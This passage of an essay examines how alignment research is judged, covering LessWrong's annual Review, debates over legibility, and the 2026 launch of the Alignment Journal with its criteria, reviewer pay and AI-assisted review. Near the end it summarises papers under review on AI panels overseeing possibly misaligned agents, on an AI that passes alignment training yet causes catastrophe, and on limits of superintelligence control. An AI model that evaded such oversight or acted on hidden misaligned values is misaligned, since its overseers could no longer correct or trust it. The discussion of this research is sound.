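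Earlier writing partly supports both sides. In a discussion of how to stop robots breaking vases, someone warned that methods that worked on current systems but failed on very intelligent ones could make the safety problem worse. MIRI's paper on value learning also said that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. So some theorists had made the distinction in advance. But one participant asked why almost nobody had explicitly predicted that the household version would be trivial for an AI at or below human level, and the quotations don't explain why.

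One defender expected AI to look fine until it went disastrously wrong, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had before it collapsed. A critic answered that a theory that allows anything to happen before the disaster should lose credibility to one that predicts events more precisely. By the rules of probability, if what happened had a 90% chance under one theory and a 50% chance under another, the odds should shift towards the first by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The defender accepted the rule but thought the two theories made the same short-term predictions, in which case the factor would be 1. The critic disagreed, because the pessimistic theories popular on LessWrong seemed to imply that it would be very hard to make GPT-4 helpful.

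Calls for bets annoyed some of the pessimists. One compared them to challenges that people are bound to lose if they accept but look bad for refusing. Another reader thought Turner had misrepresented Yudkowsky, who had claimed only that the eventual outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who knows from physics that people will one day send a probe to the Moon may still not know what rockets will be able to do in five years.

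Turner's charge applies to some kinds of agency theory more than others. Researchers can test Wentworth's claim that different minds settle on similar concepts by looking inside trained networks. Experiments can't refute a definition of ideal reasoning, because it makes no prediction about any particular network, but critics can still show that it has absurd consequences.

Both charges could be true, since Wentworth was describing the choices of researchers, funders and AI companies, and Turner was describing the culture of LessWrong. Funders could be paying for too many easy experiments while the site's readers are too lenient with theorists.

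### Two views of legibility

Both complaints are partly about legibility, or how easily a reader outside a specialism can see what a work claims and check whether it succeeded. *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), by a blogger named Elizabeth, treats legibility as a virtue separate from correctness. An exact figure for England's GDP in 1700, given with the tax records and method behind it, is legible even if it is wrong, whereas a sceptic can check almost nothing in the claim "Historically, England was rich".

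A work can also seem more legible than it is. Elizabeth had admired James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a book about the earliest states, for clearly labelling its sources and conclusions. When she tried to check the date it gave for the first walled, territorial state, she found that the first three chapters never said what a state was. A theoretical paper can likewise have complete proofs but leave the reader unable to tell what its central definition is supposed to capture.

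Elizabeth admitted that she was much more likely to walk away from an illegible argument than to answer it, because answering would mean imagining and rebutting every possible reason for it. Clear authors therefore attract more criticism than vague ones, which she called a tax on legibility. Elliott Thornley's post on coherence theorems may be an example. He stated his rule precisely enough for a reader to find a flaw in it, and then spent more than a year answering objections.

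Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, offered what he called gentle pushback in *Limits to Legibility*, published soon after Elizabeth's essay. He compared human judgement to AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at Go. Part of AlphaGo searches through sequences of moves, which a person could inspect. The rest is a neural network trained on an enormous number of games to estimate how promising a position is, and nobody can easily turn its estimates into an argument. Kulveit thinks experts often rely on something like the network, and call it intuition or taste.

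Kulveit described three dangers in constantly demanding explanations. People may invent respectable arguments for conclusions they reached by intuition. They may also think less well, as Go masters would play worse if they had to justify every move. And if someone refutes the invented argument, the expert may abandon an intuition that was better than the argument. He proposed letting experts rely on intuition but asking them to say what experience it came from, such as having played Go at national level.

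He thought some of the main disagreements about alignment were of this kind. In his view, Christiano and Yudkowsky often differ in taste, and a newcomer comparing them is like a beginner watching two Go masters disagree about a position. A commenter objected that Go masters have won many games, so anyone can verify their expertise, and that they have had many chances to correct their instincts, while alignment theorists have had no comparable practice. Kulveit replied that people could judge expertise in alignment by looking at past research and at who first made good arguments, which he thought was about as hard as judging expertise in advanced mathematics or philosophy.

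Another commenter agreed with much of the essay but feared a familiar evasion, in which someone whose argument is unclear appeals to their track record, then insists that everyone should engage with the argument when others question that record. Turner's complaint about theory is similar. Kulveit's essay also supports Wentworth's case, because the ability to recognise an important foundational problem may be the sort of taste that a researcher can't explain to a funder.

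*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 essay, took the argument further by claiming that problems which leaders and policymakers find hard to understand will probably also be hard for researchers and funders to understand, so few people will work on them. Solving the problems that everyone understands may also lead companies to deploy very powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to solve the others. The essay concluded that making an obscure problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. If so, voters who reward readable explanations of agency theory are rewarding something valuable, even when the mathematics is years old.

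### How a bias could arise

The early attention a post gets depends heavily on its title and opening paragraphs, and good posts without an appealing title or opening spread more slowly, by word of mouth. In the 2023 feedback thread, an author worried that a long post had got little attention because it was posted at the wrong time of day. Someone who seemed to speak for the site replied that the more likely cause was an opening that gave people no clear reason to read on. A paper that begins with definitions is therefore at a real disadvantage. But this favours readable work, which can be as abstract as Turner fears. Karma also explained only a modest part of the first Review's results, so most of any such bias would have to come from posts that never reached the ballot.

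Readers may also vote against conclusions they dislike. LessWrong lets people rate a comment's quality and their agreement with it separately, but gives them only one vote on a post. One user suspected that this was lowering the scores of well-researched posts with controversial conclusions. Such a bias would hurt whichever side was less popular, so it would not consistently favour theory or experiment.

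Reputation is harder to separate from quality. "Affordance Widths" almost certainly lost votes because its author was unpopular, but Wentworth's frequent success could mean that voters trust his name or that he writes good posts. One participant in the feedback thread suggested hiding usernames by default and vote totals until a post had been up for a while. Another doubted that this would do much, because Yudkowsky rarely commented and frequent commenters did not have many worshippers. Hiding names would work especially badly for specialised theory, since a regular reader could probably guess who had written a post on infra-Bayesianism.

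A defender of LessWrong pointed out that Turner's own posts had received hundreds of upvotes, and argued that votes were a better guide to the community than a few hostile replies. The upvotes are decent evidence against a general bias in favor of MIRI's views. But Turner was already well known, and an unknown writer making the same criticisms might have received fewer.

Readers who can't check the mathematics could bias the results in either direction. A software developer in the thread said they had stopped opening many posts on AI and decision theory because they lacked the background. They couldn't tell whether the community was developing a new science or producing "crackpottery", and wondered whether others were upvoting posts they didn't understand because the posts seemed important. Theory loses votes if such readers skip the posts, as Wentworth might expect, but gains votes without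 passing any test if they upvote out of respect, as Turner might expect. The two effects could also cancel out, leaving the same vote total as if everyone had understood the post.

Finally, the results depend on who takes part. Turner wrote that he slightly dreaded logging on to LessWrong. If researchers who want experimental tests give up on the site, the remaining voters will rate theory more highly, whatever its merits. Wentworth instead wanted people working on the core problems to leave and form their own community, which would mean fewer LessWrong voters able to judge foundational work. The CHAI researcher's argument about two camps applies here, since a change in the balance between camps could change the rankings without anyone changing their mind.

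*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that 100 people wrote reviews, about one for every four voters. It takes only one or two of these reviewers losing interest in a specialised subject for its posts to stop reaching the ballot.

### Comparing explanations with technical work

One way to look for a preference for easy reading is to compare two posts on related parts of agency theory from the same year, one mainly explanatory and one more technical. The results are mixed:

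- Among high-karma voters on the posts of 2019, Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" beat his more analytical "Selection vs Control".
- For 2021, Wentworth's "The Plan" finished only two places above Garrabrant's "Finite Factored Sets", which is effectively a tie.
- For 2022, the general argument of "Why Agent Foundations?" beat "Logical induction for software engineers" easily.
- For 2023, the technical "FixDT" beat "Teleosemantics!", a more philosophical post about what beliefs mean.

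Even if the explanatory post had won in all four pairs, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each post were equally likely to win. The actual evidence is weaker, because someone who already knows the results can easily pick pairs that fit a theory. The posts in each pair also differ in subject and ambition, those in two of the pairs have different authors, and "Logical induction for software engineers" is itself an explainer.

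A fair test would write up the same result in two versions, one for specialists and one for everyone else, and show each to different voters. A preference for the easier version would still not necessarily be a bias, since a clear explanation is itself a contribution.

### Hostile reviews and the anti-review

Even a hostile first review helps a post reach the final vote, so a critic who finds a mistake in a neglected post has a reason to keep quiet, and then nobody learns about the mistake. A reader raised this problem in December 2025 and noted that a critic could "lie in ambush" until someone else praised the post, but that this would take a lot of tedious checking.

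A post on specialised theory may have only one qualified reader willing to review it. If that reader is a critic with an incentive to stay quiet, the author could get no expert opinion. The incentive is weaker than it looks, though, because voters can still reject a post that a hostile review has put on the ballot.

The reader suggested two ways to keep critical reviews from counting towards eligibility. The software could treat a review as critical whenever its writer had voted against the post, or provide a separate checkbox. Either would let reviewers criticise a post without helping it qualify, but the checkbox seems better for theory. A reviewer might think a theorem correct and useful but still want to warn readers about a gap in the proof, or might vote against a post only because others deserved the places more.

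A flag would not stop a new review from attracting a post's supporters. The team member who had pointed out this effect thought its importance depended on the critic's aim. Someone attacking a popular post may welcome the attention, but someone explaining why a post is weak when most people already agree may only help it. The team member was not sure this needed solving.

The reader who wanted an "anti-review" of popular but false posts compared the existing Review to a common mistake in the Wason selection task. In this psychology puzzle, people testing a rule tend to look for examples that fit it and neglect those that could disprove it. The reader acknowledged that picking the worst popular posts would be even more socially awkward than picking the best.

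The person who suggested instead comparing karma with the Review results added that a post everyone knew was a fad would get little scrutiny, and that this was fine. People also sometimes nominated posts because they thought they were bad and wanted a retrospective. But the comparison would miss a mistaken post that voters still believed, because it would do well on both measures.

The organisers relied mainly on displaying reviews beside the winning posts. In January 2026, *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* extended the discussion phase and asked for more thorough reviews, especially critical ones, of the posts most likely to win. The organisers wrote that authors would ideally fix notable errors, but that people disagreed about what counted as an error and some errors were much harder to fix than others. They therefore planned to make sure future readers would see any major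 dispute about a post.

For the time being, the display had room for only one line of a review, so the organisers advised reviewers to polish their first sentence. One line is enough for an objection like "This has never worked on a real system", but the gap that Open Philanthropy's reviewer found in MIRI's delayed-feedback proof would take a paragraph to describe, even for a mathematician. The display also covers only winning posts, so it doesn't help a theorem that nobody reviewed.

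## The Alignment Journal and the return to formal peer review, 2026

LessWrong relies on volunteer reviewers, so an expert may never review a specialised theorem posted there. In early 2026, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced an alignment journal whose editors would find and pay reviewers. Eight years earlier, according to the EA Forum's history, the builders of the Alignment Forum had chosen online discussion over a journal because they expected it to review work faster and more comprehensively.

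Riedel and MacKinlay agreed that forums review work quickly, but not that they cover enough of it. When they announced the Alignment Journal, they described peer review as a public good in short supply, because everyone benefits when an expert sorts through new ideas but the expert gains little from doing it. On forums, trends and hype can concentrate the limited attention on a few posts. In a longer plan published that April, the journal's founders added that experts get little reward for forum reviewing because universities treat it as informal. The LessWrong Review supports the complaint about coverage, since more than half of the eligible posts from 2022 got no review.

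The founders chose a journal even though conferences dominate machine learning. A conference's yearly deadline would hold up finished papers and can make reviewers careless. Conferences save editors some work because authors who submit can review one another's papers, but the founders wanted many of their reviewers to come from neighbouring disciplines.

### From preprint to published review

Authors must first post their paper, under their own names, on a recognised preprint server. A LessWrong post is not normally enough. One of eight senior editors then takes responsibility for the paper and usually recruits an action editor, who leads the review under the senior editor's supervision. The editors can decline the paper without sending it out for review. If they keep it, they list it on the journal's website, where any researcher can offer to review it. The full board hears appeals, and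 a member of a separate advisory board can act as ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

Like a forum, the public list has the advantage of letting people who care about a subject volunteer. But under the April plan, an editor assesses each volunteer's expertise, looks for other candidates, and usually invites at most one reviewer the author suggested. A forum leaves the choice of reviewers to chance, as happened with Rohin Shah's post on coherence.

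The founders planned to tell reviewers who the author is but hide the reviewers' names from the author during the discussion. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. If they reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, though the author may publish the discussion and reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere. An error a reviewer finds in a rejected paper could therefore stay private, whereas on a forum anyone can read the comment that points it out.

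The April plan included a trial schedule of payments, which were much larger than LessWrong's prizes for reviews had been. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and the editor would double this for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered in three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered in two weeks, with the summary, would earn $1,500.

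The payment schedule suits theoretical work poorly, because its page count excludes appendices, where many theorists put their proofs. A reviewer who spent a week checking a 30-page appendix would earn nothing extra unless the editor judged the review excellent. The founders mentioned possible guidelines on "effective page length" for such cases. They also worried that payment could crowd out goodwill or tempt editors to favour their friends, and that government researchers could not accept it.

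They had already offered to pay reviewers about $850 a paper for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply in the discussion that followed. The conference deadline could explain the promptness just as well as the money. The organisers had not yet paid anyone or asked participants what they thought, so the trial provides little evidence about whether payment improves reviews.

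### The reviewer's own abstract

Each accepted paper appears with a second abstract, written by one of its reviewers. The founders first called this a "reviewer abstract" and now call it a review summary. The instructions for the ODYSSEY trial suggested 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a paper's faults instead of calling it weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

One example the Alignment journal's founders published is Daniel Herrmann's abstract for "Communication & Trust", Abram Demski's paper about updateless agents, which stick to the plan they would have chosen at the outset. Demski first defines a "fair" decision problem, roughly one that penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He then proves that in certain fair problems an updateless agent will never strictly prefer to rewrite itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. A second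 theorem gives conditions under which this trust justifies itself.

Herrmann thought the definition of fairness might matter more than the theorems. Most ways of comparing decision theories assume an answer to the question in dispute, and an agreed definition could help avoid this. He warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. He also wrote that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

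Someone deciding whether to read the paper learns far more from this abstract than from a karma score or a rank. It also separates the proofs from the definition and the assumptions, which a single vote cannot do. However, authors may withdraw their paper if they cannot get the abstract changed, so an editor who wants to avoid that has a reason to soften the criticism. The trial's organisers reported very little conflict over the abstracts. That could mean the reviewers were fair or gentle, though Herrmann's abstract is fairly frank.

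### Correctness, insight and value

In September 2026, the Alignment Journal's editors published three main criteria for accepting a paper. The first is correctness. Proofs must be valid and arguments sound, and authors must state each caveat as prominently as its seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. The rule on caveats would have helped in the coherence dispute, where writers had for years left out the completeness axiom.

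The second criterion, insight, requires a paper to advance the "principled understanding of intelligent systems". Under this criterion, a reviewer could ask whether a definition is the right one. The editors do not require strict novelty, and will accept work that explains or combines earlier results if it meets all three criteria. The 2016 referees' disagreement over whether MIRI's delayed-feedback paper was new would matter less under this policy.

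The third criterion, value, is that for "at least some alignment researchers" nothing else should be more worth reading at the moment. The word "some" largely answers the CHAI researcher who objected to one camp ranking another's work, because a paper on agent foundations can qualify even if most people who experiment on language models have no use for it. In a very small subject, however, the author's collaborators may be the only readers who value a paper and also the only people able to review it. In April the founders had not settled a policy on conflicts of interest.

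None of the criteria directly covers whether a theorem bears on real AI systems. The founders wrote in their announcement that an academic venue should not be too confident that it can judge a paper's long-term effect on the world. Doubts about practical relevance like those of Open Philanthropy's advisers would probably not be enough for the new journal to reject a paper. The editors also do not judge whether a whole research programme deserves funding.

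### What the editors will and won't consider

The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Their examples include theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Agent foundations is among the subjects they especially welcome. They also ask for more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain.

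Some well-known forum posts would suit this scope if rewritten as papers. Elliott Thornley's attack on coherence theorems is a refutation, and Chan, Lang and Jenner's study of natural abstractions combines synthesis, proofs and criticism. Richard Ngo's "Realism about rationality" would probably fail the test of being precise enough to be wrong, because it is deliberately vague.

The editors say they will decline agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis. That probably excludes Wentworth's "The Plan" and the Shallow reviews. "Embedded Agency" is harder to classify. It proves almost nothing and reads partly as an agenda, but it gave many readers their first clear idea of the problem, which an editor could reasonably count as a conceptual contribution.

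The forums therefore still do several jobs that the journal does not. Donors need comparisons of research programmes, and newcomers need lists of who is working on what. The journal will not check an influential essay unless its author submits it. Early ideas may be useful to colleagues even when they are too vague to referee. The journal also judges papers when they are new, whereas the LessWrong Review waits at least a year. The April plan did, however, include retrospective awards such as a paper of the year.

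Grant-makers do judge programmes, usually in private. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its reviewers had to decide whether proposed work was worth funding, which the journal's reviewers never do. The review was closed, so other researchers cannot learn from the reasons for more than 740 refusals. Open Philanthropy's decision to publish most of its 2016 reviews of MIRI remains unusual.

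### Can anyone referee speculative philosophy?

A reader commenting on the first announcement asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including work not yet clear even to its author. The reader thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical and lacked foundational concepts, but admitted that such work would be especially hard to review.

One team member replied that the journal could review a field properly only if it had a good editor in that field. They thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish work with less objective standards, since even a slight reputation for softness could hurt it early on, though they conceded that importance is subjective in pure mathematics too. They asked whether reviewers could improve this kind of philosophy, and whether other researchers would learn anything from a paper's acceptance. But they saw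 no point in a journal that excluded "the sort of work that actually matters", and asked for a list of papers that were good examples of this kind of work.

The reader suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory. They also hoped to see investigations like some exploratory essays on agency, but accepted that these essays probably could not go in a journal. The scope published in September makes roughly the same distinction. It includes moral philosophy and metaethics, and the board now has a philosopher, Seth Lazar, but an argument must still be definite enough for a critic to show that it is mistaken. Philosophers often spend years making an idea that definite, and for now they will have to get criticism of less developed ideas elsewhere.

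### Editors and funders

Two of the other senior editors have long taken part in debates about how to judge theory. Vanessa Kosoy wrote many of the LessWrong reviews of neglected mathematical posts, and Jan Kulveit defended experts who rely on intuitions they can't fully explain. The board also includes the mathematician Daniel Murfet and four academics: Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Tim Rudner of Toronto, Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, who also leads a team at Google DeepMind.

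The seven advisers include Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI; Vincent Conitzer, who helped write the theory of bounded inductive rationality; and Paul Christiano, who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Advisers do not normally handle papers. With this group, a paper on agent foundations is much more likely to reach an editor who understands its purpose than at a journal in a neighbouring discipline.

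The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added some money, and NTT Research provides in-kind support. A commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making their own kind of research more prestigious. A team member answered that the risk of bias from company money would outweigh its benefits, but that they would consider personal donations from people who work at such companies.

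### AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs

The Alignment Journal's founders do not plan to ban authors or reviewers from using language models, and in a spring 2026 post they described several uses of their own. Software would flag errors in new submissions that an editor could confirm by reading a paragraph or two, and it would suggest reviewers. Conventional reviewer-matching tools infer which subjects are related largely from citations, so they can miss the connection between two communities that study the same thing under different names and never cite each other. A language model might detect the overlap, which would be useful in a field where forum writers and academics often ignore one another.

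The editors may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper for about $30. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it does not influence what they look for.

The best evidence on such reports comes from the AAAI-26 conference, whose organisers gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2, was in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation. These figures are a rough guide at best, because people chose whether to answer the survey and better models have since been released. The machine learning journal TMLR began a trial with a similar division of labour in July 2026. Every submission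 gets one AI review, which assesses only whether the work is sound, alongside the usual human reviews.

Proof checkers such as Lean test soundness more rigorously. Once someone has written a theorem and its proof in a formal language, the software checks that each step follows. Formalising MIRI's delayed-feedback proof would have exposed the gap that a referee found in 2016. A human must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, and no checker can decide whether the definitions are good. Herrmann's warnings about Demski's paper would all still apply even if a computer had verified both theorems.

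The coherence dispute shows how formalisation could help even when the cited theorems are correct. A proof checker would have accepted the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and people could still have cited it for something it does not imply. But anyone who tried to formalise the claim they wanted, that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, would have been unable to prove it without assuming completeness.

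Judging insight and value is harder to automate. The founders are interested in a proposal for an AI to arbitrate between authors and reviewers, on the theory that following an argument between two informed people is easier than writing a review. They expect it to work better for factual disputes than for disputes about a paper's importance, which they think often depend on taste that experts can't easily put into words. Authors also may not understand what they submit. In September 2026 an editor at TMLR described inviting authors to discuss ten papers headed for rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

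### The first papers under review

The editors invited selected authors in September and opened submissions to everyone in October, as planned. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. The journal's homepage then listed four papers under review.

One of the papers extends the theorem that general agents contain world models to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe their whole environment. It also weakens the definition of a general agent. These changes answer some doubts about whether the theorem applies to realistic systems, but reviewers will still have to consider whether an approximate reconstruction of the environment obtained by querying the agent is what people mean by a world model.

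Another paper examines when a person can safely let a panel of possibly misaligned AI systems approve an agent's actions. Each system reports whether a proposal would be better than some baseline by its own standards. Suppose the person's gain is never less than a weighted sum of the systems' gains, with no negative weights. Then if every system approves, the person cannot lose, even if no single system shares the person's goals. To tolerate *k* objections, the condition must still hold after removing any *k* members of the panel. The paper proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

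The third models how an AI could pass idealised alignment training and still cause a catastrophe by optimising slightly wrong values. The fourth, "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", surveys 23 proposed ways of controlling superintelligent AI and concentrates on their limitations. Under the April plan, the editors list papers only after the initial screening, so they apparently thought this survey might offer more synthesis than the ones they decline.

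The survey had also attracted the most reviewers, with two of the three it needed. The paper on world models had one of two, and the other two papers had none, so the journal had filled three of nine reviewer places on the day it opened to everyone. No accepted paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, about six weeks later. The founders eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission, but they had warned that they would be slower at first.
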